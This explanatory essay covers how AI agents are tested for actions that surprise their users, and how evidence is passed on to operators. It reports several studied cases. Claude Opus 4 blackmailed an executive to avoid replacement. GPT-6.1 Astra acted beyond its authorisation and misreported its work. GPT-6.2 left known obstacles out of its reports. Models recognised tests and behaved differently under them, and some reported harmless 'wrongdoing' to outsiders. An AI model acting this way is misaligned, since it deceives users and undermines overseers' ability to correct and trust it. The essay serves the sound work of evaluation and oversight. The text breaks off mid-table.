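Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one language model to audit another. A researcher writes a plain-language description of a situation to explore. The auditor model simulates the user and the results of the audited model's tool calls, and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A third model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception, and people read the ones with the worst scores.

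Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. In some audits, the agent came across apparent wrongdoing in a fictional organisation and could report it to outsiders. Some models did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Few users who asked an agent to go through company documents would expect it to do this.

Petri's scores don't measure how often a behaviour will occur in use. The auditor deliberately steers towards problems, so a behaviour that appears in 10% of audits may be far rarer in ordinary use. The scoring model also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain a serious unrequested action, and the scoring model flags 90% of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so about 8% of the flagged transcripts will contain such an action. People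 have to read the flagged transcripts before they can rely on the count.

Other tests check whether an agent respects limits that the user has set. They give the agent a legitimate task and a tempting but unauthorised way to finish it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Astra respects warnings and automated reviews, and whether it avoids a honeypot, an opening that testers have planted, while it works on difficult hacking problems. Separate tests look for deception, for example when Astra's search tool is broken, and for misaligned behaviour in realistic work settings.

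A test that only counts completed tasks might reward overstepping, since an agent can finish some tasks only by ignoring a restriction.

Contrived scenarios can produce alarming rates of harmful behavior that are hard to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result shows that the model could do something almost no user would predict, but not how likely this is in ordinary office use.

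### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of this kind. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes two problems. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had or had not done.

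Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and also cited the way it reported its work to the user (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Exceeding instructions is worse when the agent also leaves the action out of its report. A user who finds out about the action is surprised, but can correct their mental model of the agent and restrict it next time. If the report omits the action, the user isn't surprised and keeps trusting the agent as before. A test that relied on users to report surprises would therefore miss the most serious cases, so testers have to compare the agent's report with its action log.

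The decision shows that a developer can treat overstepping as a reason not to release a capable model. It is harder to tell how strict the standard was, because neither news report gives a failure rate or the threshold the model missed, and OpenAI both ran the tests and judged the results.

OpenAI did release the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a section on "blocker deception". Its summary, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. An operator who reads such a report may think a task is finished when part of it failed,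 and discover the omission much later.

thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve and the challenge grows. That is a reasonable worry, although the scores alone can't settle it. A fixed test can show that a new model is no worse on the same tasks. Users, however, tend to give a more capable agent harder work and wider permissions, and the old tasks may no longer resemble what it does.

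Outside testers may make such judgements easier to check. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

### Rare actions and recognised tests

An audit can easily miss an action that happens once in 10,000 tasks, but a service that handles a million tasks a day will produce it about 100 times a day. Steering the agent towards trouble, as Petri does, makes testers more likely to find the action, but they can no longer estimate how common it is. Developers therefore also monitor for it after testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes close monitoring of models' behaviour while the company uses them internally.

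Running more tests helps less if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Models have improved a lot since then. According to the summary that thezvi reproduces, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

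A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion it reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. The gap is still large enough that testers should not assume a model will behave the same way in real use as in a test it recognises.

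Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and oversteps its instructions in 1% of those, but in 10% of the tests that it takes for real work. The testers will measure an average of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Users' tasks are real, so users would experience something closer to 10%. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, as thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra already did, so testers can't rely on setting aside the runs where the model writes that it suspects a test. Test recognition can also distort results in the other direction, since a model that treats a scenario as a puzzle may do things it would not do to a real customer.

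### Testing with real work

Testers can make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks. In a deployment simulation, they take records of past work, give the same requests to the new model with simulated tools, and count the unwanted actions. Because the mix of tasks is roughly the same as in real use, testers can estimate how often each surprise would occur, which they need to know to rank the surprises. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated internal traffic to Codex.

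The simulation becomes less faithful once the new model does something the old one did not, because the records contain no real response to that action and the simulator has to invent one. A company's own engineers also use a coding agent differently from the way its customers do. They are more likely to notice a strange command, and they may rarely give the vague instructions that lead an agent to overstep.

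Porter and colleagues propose a way to observe a system in real situations before it has the power to do harm. They compare it to the training of medical residents, who learn all the skills but practise the least risky ones first, under supervision. The developers field only the system's safest capability. While the system does that work, it records what it would have done with its riskier capabilities, and testers use the record to decide whether to allow those capabilities.

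For an email agent, this could mean letting it read and label messages in a user's real, full-size inbox but only list the deletions it would make. The user could write down beforehand which messages they expect it to choose. Each difference between the two lists would be a potential surprise, found before the agent deleted anything. Because the proposed deletions have no consequences, however, testers would see only the agent's first choice, not what it would do next, such as whether it would stop when the user told it to.

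## What evidence should operators receive before they use the system?

After finding actions that surprise users, testers still have to tell users about them. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, testing should establish when a system works, when it is ineffective or unsafe, and when its performance is uncertain. Operators need all three findings because otherwise they can't distinguish a condition that nobody has tested from one in which the system has never failed.

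In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot air defence system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Razin and Alexander (2024) report in *Developing AI Trust* that the Army's pre-war tests had used a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, whereas the war involved tens of thousands of friendly flights, many with features that had not appeared in any test. The operators had time to examine the radar tracks and stop both engagements, but they had been trained to trust the system.

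The Patriot's record against missiles was therefore poor evidence of how it would handle friendly aircraft. Reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War also gave operators grounds for suspicion. Many things contributed to the two shootdowns, so we can't know whether a better briefing would have prevented them, but it would have given the operators a reason to check.

### A one-page statement

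Testers can turn their results into a page that an operator reads before using the system. They first choose a tolerable failure rate for the task, ideally before seeing the results. They then group the test runs by conditions the operator can recognise and work out the range of plausible failure rates for each group.

- If even the highest plausible rate is tolerable, the page recommends the system for that condition.
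- If even the lowest plausible rate is too high, the page warns against using it.
- If the range includes both tolerable and intolerable rates, the page lists the condition as unknown.

Suppose testers of an email agent will tolerate unapproved deletions in at most 1% of tasks. In 600 tasks on inboxes of up to 4,000 messages, the agent deleted nothing without approval, so the rate there is probably no higher than 0.5%. On larger inboxes, it deleted messages without approval in 38 of 200 tasks, and the true rate is unlikely to be below 14%. The testers ran only 12 tasks on shared inboxes. None of them involved an unapproved deletion, but the rate could still be as high as 22%.

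The following page is an illustration, and all its details are invented.

| Email agent | What the operator should know |
|---|---|
| **Use it for** | Sorting and archiving in your own inbox, up to 4,000 messages. It deleted nothing without approval in 600 test tasks. |
| **Do not use it for** | Clearing out larger inboxes. It deleted mail without approval in 38 of 200 test tasks, because the software can drop your instructions during a long job. |
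| **Not known** | Shared inboxes (only 12 test tasks) and mail in languages other than English (no tests). |
| **Normal, but may surprise you** | When you ask it to send an email, it sends it at once, without a preview. It may save a file of notes in your folder. |
| **If something goes wrong** | Close the program on the computer. A message from your phone may not stop it. |
| **Applies to** | Version 3.2 with standard settings. An update needs a new page. |

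The page describes the limit by inbox size because operators can see that. The actual cause is compaction, which operators can't easily foresee. Inbox size is an imperfect substitute, since a few very long emails might trigger compaction in a small inbox. The short explanation about dropped instructions helps because an operator who has read it may be wary of any long job, including kinds the page doesn't mention.

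Operators seldom need more explanation than this. Razin and Alexander argue that operators must understand what the system is meant to do and when to expect it to do so, but that its exact workings matter less to them than to a tester. They also warn that extra information can add to an operator's workload, and that some people trust a system more simply because it comes with an explanation, whether or not they have examined the explanation.

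### Accuracy figures

The simplest evidence to give operators is how often the system was right in testing. In the example above, the agent deleted nothing without approval in 774 of 812 tasks, or 95%, but that figure is wrong both for people with small inboxes and for people with large ones.

Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that a person who knows a system is 99% accurate still can't tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred it gets wrong. If the case differs from anything in the test data, the 99% may not apply at all. A high score also doesn't help if the system does the wrong job. Razin and Alexander give the example of a system that is 93% accurate at a different task from the one the operator thinks it is doing.

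People respond to accuracy figures. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates. Participants made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy that participants observed. They measured trust by how often people switched to the model's answer and by what people said about it.

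Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they had observed. Operators can therefore form expectations from a stated figure, but they will revise them with experience. The participants were not experts and had little to lose from a bad prediction, so these effects may be larger or smaller for trained operators.

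Brief experience with a system does not reliably correct an operator's expectations of it. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and each operator tries it on 20 cases. About 12% of operators will see no errors, and about 13% will see four or more. The first group will tend to think the system is nearly perfect, and the second that it is right at most 80% of the time. Giving operators the success rate from thousands of tests corrects for this luck, provided that the tests resemble their own work.

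Because of the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found, starting with one impressive average may distort an operator's judgement for some time, and on other tasks too. Separate figures for each task give operators a better starting point.

The wording of the figure matters too. Cancro and colleagues found that researchers use "confidence" in conflicting ways. In one paper it means past performance, and in another, how closely the present case matches the training data. An operator who reads "90% confidence" can't know which is meant. "Correct in 9 of 10 test cases like this one" is harder to misread, as long as the page explains which cases count as "like this one".

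### Descriptions of where a system fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a more specific kind of evidence, behaviour descriptions, which tell people how well a system performs on a particular group of cases. The study had 225 participants and three tasks: detecting fake reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds.

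The descriptions could make people and the AI system more accurate together because they helped people notice when the system was wrong and led them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. Warning people about a weakness therefore need not make them distrust the whole system.

One sentence telling operators where a system performs poorly could make their decisions more accurate. In a made-up example, an AI system identifies 95% of birds correctly in ordinary photographs but only 40% in photographs taken against the light, which make up a fifth of the total. A person working alone gets 75% right in both. Operators who always accept the system's answer would be right 84% of the time. If they knew about the weakness and judged the photographs taken against the light themselves, they would be right 91% of the time.

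| How the person uses the system | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% |
| Always follows it | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84% |
| Follows it except against the light | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91% |

The last row shows what Cancro and colleagues call complementary performance, in which the person accepts the system's answer when it is likely to do better than they would and rejects it otherwise. Reaching 91% takes only a description of one weakness, but the person has to be able to recognise a photograph taken against the light. If the weakness concerned a pattern in the pixels that people can't see, describing it would be useless.

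In all three of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, people judged one item at a time. An operator who delegates a long job to an agent may not be watching when a difficult case comes up, and must decide beforehand whether to delegate the job. The description therefore has to refer to something the operator can see before the job starts, such as the size of the inbox. Testers can describe only the failures they have found, so the page also needs an entry for what is still unknown.

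### Summaries of critical moments

Testers may be unable to neatly describe the weaknesses of a robot that learned by trial and error, but they can show operators examples of its behaviour instead. They need to choose these examples carefully, because most of what a robot does is uneventful.

One way to select them uses the robot's own estimates. Many systems trained by trial and error store a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. It is the total reward the system expects if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. In *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), Amir and Amir measure the importance of a situation as

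I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

which is the difference between the best and the worst available action. Their program then builds a short video summary from the most important situations.

Suppose a delivery robot can go straight, turn left or turn right. In an open corridor, it values these actions at 10, 9.8 and 9.7. The importance is the gap between the highest and lowest values, which is only 0.3 here because the choice matters little. At the top of a staircase, the values are 10, 9 and −100, since turning right would send the robot down the stairs. The importance is 110, so the summary includes the staircase but not the corridor.

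Amir and Amir tested their summaries with agents that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. People who saw these summaries judged the agents' abilities better than people who saw other kinds. Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, similarly chose situations in which one action is much better than the average of the alternatives. In their user studies, people who saw a robot's critical situations made better-informed decisions about whether to deploy it and when to take control.

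Taking control at the right time is close to what operators have to do, so the result is encouraging. But the robot's estimates determine what the summary contains. If the robot has not learned that stairs are dangerous, it will value all three actions about equally there, and the summary will omit the staircase. An alert operator might notice the omission and conclude that the robot hasn't learned about the danger, but one who knows less about the building might see only sensible decisions and trust the robot too much.

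AI agents built on language models generally don't provide a value for every possible action. Testers could still choose which moments to show operators based on their consequences, such as when the agent deletes, sends or pays for something. This method doesn't rely on the agent to identify which moments matter. A summary for new users of OpenClaw might show it sending an email without a preview.

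### Practice that includes failures

Reading about a failure may not prepare an operator to deal with one, because people can know something and still not apply it when they need to, as happened with some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied. Operators need to practise situations in which the system fails as well as those in which it succeeds.

Trainees are unlikely to see the system fail during ordinary practice. If it fails in 1% of tasks, a trainee has only an 18% chance of seeing a failure in 20 tasks. Trainers therefore have to stage failures, preferably in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. But a trainee who sees five failures in 20 tasks may conclude that the system fails a quarter of the time, so trainers should explain that they staged the failures and give the failure rate from testing.

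Razin and Alexander recommend that training explain the system's operating envelope and that operators start with small or low-risk tasks. They also recommend handing functions over to the system one at a time, partly because a failure in one function can reduce trust in unrelated ones. They report that, depending on the task, people can't form initial trust in a system whose performance is below about 70% to 85%, which is a reason to begin with work the system does well. But training that covered only such work would repeat the mistake made with the Patriot operators, who learned to rely on the system but not when to question it.

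They base their case for this kind of training on a review of research and on accidents, not on an experiment comparing courses. The advice is sensible, but trainers would still have to decide how many failures to include and how soon to introduce them.

Practice also provides evidence of how well operators understand the agent. If trained people still can't predict what it will do with a large inbox, the one-page statement or the training has failed, even if every sentence on the page is correct. Testers can check whether the page helps by giving the same prediction questions to people who have read it and people who haven't.

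### How an assurance case works

A one-page statement gives conclusions, and somebody has to check that the evidence supports them. An assurance case sets out the whole argument so that they can do this. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a common form made up of claims, arguments, evidence and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim.

The developers first state the main claim they want to establish, then divide it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They explain why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why these together establish the main one. They also write down each doubt and answer it, or change the system if they can't.

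Here is how the case might look for the invented email agent.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| **Main claim** | The agent can sort a personal inbox of up to 4,000 messages without deleting anything the user has not approved. |
| **Narrower claims** | 1. The instruction to wait for approval remains in the text that the model receives. 2. The model follows the instruction when it receives it. 3. Users keep to the size limit. |
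| **Evidence** | 1. Saved inputs from the test runs. 2. The results of 600 test tasks. 3. A trial with new users who have read the one-page statement. |
| **Argument** | A deletion needs approval as long as the instruction is present and the model follows it. Both held in testing, and users stay within the tested conditions. |
| **Doubt** | A few very long emails could trigger compaction in a small inbox. |

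Testers might address the doubt by filling a small inbox with long emails. If the instruction disappears, the main claim is false as written. The developer could narrow the claim further or change the software to block all deletions until the user presses a button. The second option is better because the claim would no longer depend on the model retaining the instruction. That change would require new tests and a new page for operators.

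This is why the guidebook recommends developing the case alongside the system. Developers can change the design in response to a doubt recorded early, but if the doubt emerges just before release, they are more likely to add another warning for the user to read.

The third narrower claim is easy to leave out because it concerns people rather than the software. It reflects Tate's condition that people who work with a system must dependably use it correctly. For example, an email agent that is safe only in small inboxes is not trustworthy if its users routinely connect it to large ones.

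Assurance cases take a lot of time and can become hard to manage. The guidebook also notes that it is hard to judge how much confidence a case deserves overall. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of the three narrower claims, they can be only about 86% sure that all three are true, assuming the claims are independent. Real claims often depend on one another, and the 95% may be a matter of opinion. The argument connecting the claims can also be wrong. A well-organised case makes these weaknesses easier to find but doesn't remove them.

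### Certifying one task at a time

Task-based certification lets an authority approve a system one task at a time. Testers divide a job into tasks, build realistic scenarios for each, and decide what accuracy, speed and safety each task requires. The authority then permits only the tasks for which there is enough evidence. The guidebook compares this to the way people gain qualifications during training.

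An email agent might first get permission to label messages, then to draft replies, and only much later to delete anything. Regulators already do something similar with twin-engined airliners, allowing them to fly farther from the nearest suitable airport as evidence of an engine's reliability accumulates.

A list of approved tasks is easier for an operator to use than a general score. The guidebook suggests that such a list can also help people match their trust to each task. This is plausible given how far people generalise from one task to another, but the guidebook reports no experiment to confirm it.

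The method has several drawbacks. Realistic scenarios take time and expertise to build, and assessors may disagree about whether a system handled a complicated decision well. The method also assumes that the system will improve and take on more tasks, which some systems never need to do.

Approving tasks separately can miss problems that arise when a system combines them. An agent may be safe when it only reads mail or only sends messages the user dictates. If it can do both, text in an incoming email might cause it to forward private information to a stranger. Certifiers therefore need to test the combinations they intend to allow.

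A certificate also becomes less reliable as the system changes. Razin and Alexander call for repeated assessment because AI systems can learn and real conditions can come to differ from their training data. The developer of a commercial AI agent may also replace the underlying model without renaming the product. The operator should at least be told that this has happened and which approvals still apply.

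### Certifiers, commanders and daily users

A full assurance case suits a certifier, who has the time and training to look for gaps in it. Tate argues that other people need different arguments because they make different decisions. He lists many parties with an interest in a self-driving car, including governments, insurers, passengers and other road users. They differ in technical knowledge and in how much risk they will accept. Other drivers also affect how safe the car is, because their behaviour depends on what they expect it to do.

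A military commander deciding whether to use a system on a particular mission needs the main claims, the conditions behind them and the doubts that remain open, and can usually leave the test logs to the certifier. If the mission is at night and all the tests were by day, that fact may matter more than the rest of the case. The daily user needs the one-page statement. All of these documents should come from the same evidence, so that the long version supports every claim in the short one.

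AI developers publish their test results mainly in system cards. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, the model leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra does, which matters to daily users. A certifier or safety researcher can use this result to compare models. A company choosing an agent for its staff might respond by requiring an action log.

Someone who only wants the agent to prepare a spreadsheet needs a different version of the finding, such as "The agent may report that a task is finished when part of it failed. Check the result before you rely on it." The comparison with GPT-6 Astra means little to users who never worked with that model, and they can't tell from it how often an omission will occur in their own work.

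The model's developer can't write the whole statement for every user, because a general-purpose model has no single stated use. The same model may draft letters in one product and have permission to delete databases in another. The company that builds the product chooses the tools, permissions and approval steps, so it is in the best position to write the one-page statement. It needs the developer's results in enough detail to see which ones apply to its product.

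### Can a developer build trust in?

Tate objects to the common advice that developers should "build trust in" to their systems. He argues that no important kind of trust can come from design and testing alone. A maker can produce a durable garment or an accurate watch in a workshop, but trust is another person's state of mind, and it changes with what that person sees, learns and hears from others.

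Tate's second reason is that people use the word "trust" for several needs. A regulator needs assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to permit a stated use, while an operator needs to rely on the system appropriately. A feature or report that serves one may not help the other. Tate also thinks no existing method lets designers predict how to produce the right trust in each group, so they will often have to find out by trial and error with the people concerned.

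Medical imaging gives his argument some support. AI systems for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but Tate reports that in clinical practice they raised costs without improving detection, and that some patients had worse outcomes. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are taking part in an experiment. Passing a test with human users did not ensure that doctors would use the systems well in a hospital.

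In 2023, the Department of Defense set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which may seem to attempt what Tate rejects. The department's briefing slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, describe CaTE as a systems engineering approach to developing trust with the operator during design and testing.

CaTE and Tate disagree less than this suggests. The slides state that the work must include training, so CaTE doesn't rely on design and testing alone. They also list evidence for assurance separately from the calibration of trust, much as Tate separates what a regulator needs from what an operator needs. Tate, in turn, doesn't want developers to leave operators until the end. He warns that many problems between people and machines originate in the design, and that later changes to training or the interface generally can't fix them. Both positions therefore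 support involving operators early and continuing to work on their reliance after testing ends.

Tate's argument still implies a limit on what CaTE can achieve. Soldiers who take part in testing may learn exactly how far to trust a drone, but soldiers who receive it later get only the improved design, the training course and the written evidence. CaTE would have to show that these are enough for people who took no part in the tests.

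Its published work has not reached that point. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe an Army laboratory's contribution to the programme, which collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. These ranged from a tabletop war game to live exercises with drones and armed four-legged robots. At some events, soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after using the equipment. Comparing their answers could show whether training or experience changes trust more.

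The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because existing ones did not cover the risks of combat. For example, soldiers had to compare the system with a human "battle buddy". The researchers analysed which answers went together and found four groups. One group made little sense because its questions were positive about trust but counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They were still analysing the data when they published.

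Even a good questionnaire would measure only how much soldiers trust a system. To judge whether that trust is calibrated, researchers also need to know how well the system performed for them. One of the live events suited this because it divided 18 soldiers into three groups that used a drone with different levels of success. If trust is calibrated, the groups whose drone performed better should trust it more. With so few soldiers in each group, only a large difference would be convincing, and the exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

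## What should the system tell its operator while it works?

Testers can't try every case, and an operator may forget a warning read weeks earlier. Messages from the running system can prevent some of the surprises that remain. The system can announce an action its operator probably doesn't expect, show how confident it is, or ask for approval before acting. But every message takes attention, and a more detailed message is not always more useful.

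### Announcing an unexpected action

Researchers developing teams of autonomous agents at SRI International sometimes saw an agent suddenly turn away from its destination. They almost always suspected a fault, then found that the agent had a good reason. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent should work out when its next action is likely to surprise people and explain the action beforehand. This also gives the user a chance to change the plan, for example by sending a different drone.

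To do this, the agent needs to estimate what the user expects. Gervasio and colleagues base this estimate on general expectations that people have of a cooperative partner, not on a model of each person's beliefs. The agent sends a message when it is about to violate one of these expectations. Most of their examples involve firefighting drones.

| What people expect of the agent | When it sends a message | Example of the explanation |
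|---|---|---|
| It acts as it did in similar situations. | Its logs show that it usually acted differently. | An engine fire has forced it to abort a rescue. |
| It follows normal procedure. | The conditions behind the action are rare. | A fire that it would normally leave alone is blocking an urgent evacuation. |
| It has the same information as the user. | The decision depends on something the user may not know. | An unusual route is the fastest in current traffic. |
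| It respects stated preferences. | It has to violate one. | It is entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerous winds. |
| It chooses the obvious option. | Another option works about as well. | Putting out two fires in the opposite order would be just as effective. |
| It keeps to its plan. | It changes its target. | It is diverting to a group threatened by a fast-growing fire. |
| It moves towards its goal. | Its path seems to lead elsewhere. | It has to collect equipment from a depot. |

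There is little direct evidence for this method. Four people tried to follow what simulated drones were doing, and all four found the advance explanations useful. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared robots that explained a failure afterwards with robots that predicted the problem and explained it in advance. People rated the advance explanations as more timely and easier to understand, and had more trust in the robots that gave them.

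General expectations also don't fit every user. An operator who knows about the equipment depot doesn't need the message about it. More seriously, an agent can surprise people by doing what it always does. OpenClaw regularly sent emails without a preview, so comparing its behavior with its own logs would have shown nothing unusual, yet the students who tried it objected. Developers could catch some of these surprises by taking the wrong predictions that testers collect from users and adding them to the agent's list of expectations.

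### What explanations change

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested a simpler advance explanation, which described the robot's general behaviour. Sixty people played the computer game Snake while a small robot drove across a large map beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half were also told that the robot was meant to avoid those squares. Each person watched three trips of about a minute, and the robot entered one of those squares on two of them.

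The researchers used the game to measure trust, because someone who relies on a robot can spend less time watching it. On the first two trips, people with the explanation tended to press more keys and lose the game less often, but by the third trip the difference had disappeared. The explanation had no significant effect, either on individual trips or over the whole experiment. At best, it let newcomers watch the robot less until they had seen it work.

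The explanation did not raise people's trust ratings, but it did help them recognise errors as faults. People who had the explanation and then saw the robot enter a forbidden square gave the highest ratings of how far it was malfunctioning. Both groups reported these errors quickly and accurately, so those with the explanation played better without overlooking errors.

An explanation can matter more when the person has to decide whether to follow the robot. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 140 people searched buildings in an online simulation. A robot scouted each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal and restarted the mission.

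One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and sometimes missed armed gunmen. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, some also saw its confidence as a percentage, and others were told what each sensor had detected. The robot generated these explanations from the probabilities and sensor readings behind its decision.

| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
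|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot:** correct decisions by the person | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| **Faulty robot:** successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| **Faulty robot:** trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| **Reliable robot:** correct decisions by the person | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| **Reliable robot:** trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |

Both kinds of explanation greatly improved decisions with the faulty robot but made no significant difference with the reliable one. The explanations worked because the robot had several sensors. When the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up hostile voices, the robot's confidence fell and the sensor report showed the conflict. A robot with only a camera could have missed the gunman and still reported high confidence.

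The trust ratings are harder to interpret. When the robot gave its confidence as a percentage, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the reliable one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people found the faulty robot more useful when they could tell from its messages when to doubt it. Trusting it would then be reasonable for this task. But people couldn't tell from the percentage that the camera was broken, and those who saw the percentage still felt they understood how the robot made decisions. They might rely on the same robot for a job that depended entirely on the camera.

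### Showing current confidence

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence display can change from case to case, which can help an operator judge which cases to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) compared the two in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with a computer aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence.

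The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. These results are stronger evidence than a rating of how helpful a display seems, because the display changed what trained pilots did.

The confidence levels a system displays have to be accurate. When it shows 90% confidence, it should be right about nine times in ten, and testers can check this by comparing its figures with its results. They should do the same when an AI agent writes "I'm 90% sure", since a language model can produce that phrase without calculating a probability.

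Operators can also stop noticing a figure that is always on the screen. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, describe an earlier experiment in which people kept relying too much on a system despite a constant display of its reliability, but an additional signal helped. Fukuchi and Yamada therefore built a program that shows the confidence figure only when it is likely to improve the person's decision.

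The program predicts the probability *r* that a person will give the current task to the AI system, both with and without the figure. It compares each prediction with the probability *p* that the system will succeed. The gap is

gap = |r − p|.

Suppose the system has a 30% chance of succeeding at a task. The operator would hand over the task with a probability of 80% without seeing that figure, and 40% after seeing it. Showing the figure reduces the gap between the operator's probability of handing over the task and the system's chance of success from 50 points to 10, so the system shows it. If the operator would hand over the task with a probability of 35% without seeing the figure, the gap is already only 5 points, and the system can leave the figure out.

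Fukuchi and Yamada tested this on distorted text images, which people could read themselves or give to an AI system that got about half of them right. When the researchers left out figures at random, people made worse choices about when to use the system. When a program chose which figures to leave out, how many it showed made little difference to people's choices. But the program had learned from the choices of 151 earlier participants doing the same task. A new system would have no such record, so its developers might have to show the figure more often at first.

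### The surprise index

A system can also check whether events match its own forecast. One measure for this is the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of every outcome that the system considered no more likely than the one that occurred:

SI(x) = the sum of p(y) over all outcomes y for which p(y) ≤ p(x).

Suppose a delivery robot forecasts that getting through a corridor has a 60% chance of taking 2 minutes, 25% of taking 3, 10% of taking 4, 4% of taking 5 and 1% of taking 6. If the trip takes 2 minutes, no outcome was more likely, so the surprise index is 1. If it takes 5 minutes, the index is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, which means a larger surprise because, despite the name, the index falls as surprise grows.

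In *Event-Triggered Robot Self-Assessment to Aid in Autonomy Adjustment* (2024), Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir use an index of this kind to decide when a robot should reassess its chances of completing a task. The robot can then warn its operator that conditions have changed, before it fails. The threshold for a warning involves a trade-off. Even if the forecast in the example is perfect, the index will be 0.05 or lower on one trip in 20. A robot that warned its operator at 0.05 or lower would give about five false alarms in a day of 100 such trips.

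A system with a vague forecast may never give a warning. If the robot considers all five times equally likely, the index is 1 whatever happens. The system also can't react to anything its sensors don't measure. The software in the Uber crash had a related weakness, because it kept discarding the history that could have shown its forecasts were failing.

Most importantly, the index measures how far events depart from the system's forecast, not from the operator's expectations. When compaction removed Summer Yue's instruction, OpenClaw was working as designed, so a check against its own forecast might have found nothing wrong. Such a system would need a separate check that compares its next action with the user's instructions.

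### Deciding when an agent should ask

For some actions, a warning or a confidence figure isn't enough, and the agent should wait for approval. The OpenClaw email that students regretted delegating couldn't be taken back and was visible to someone else. Developers can use these two properties to decide how much say the user should have.

| | Only the user is affected | Other people will see it |
|---|---|---|
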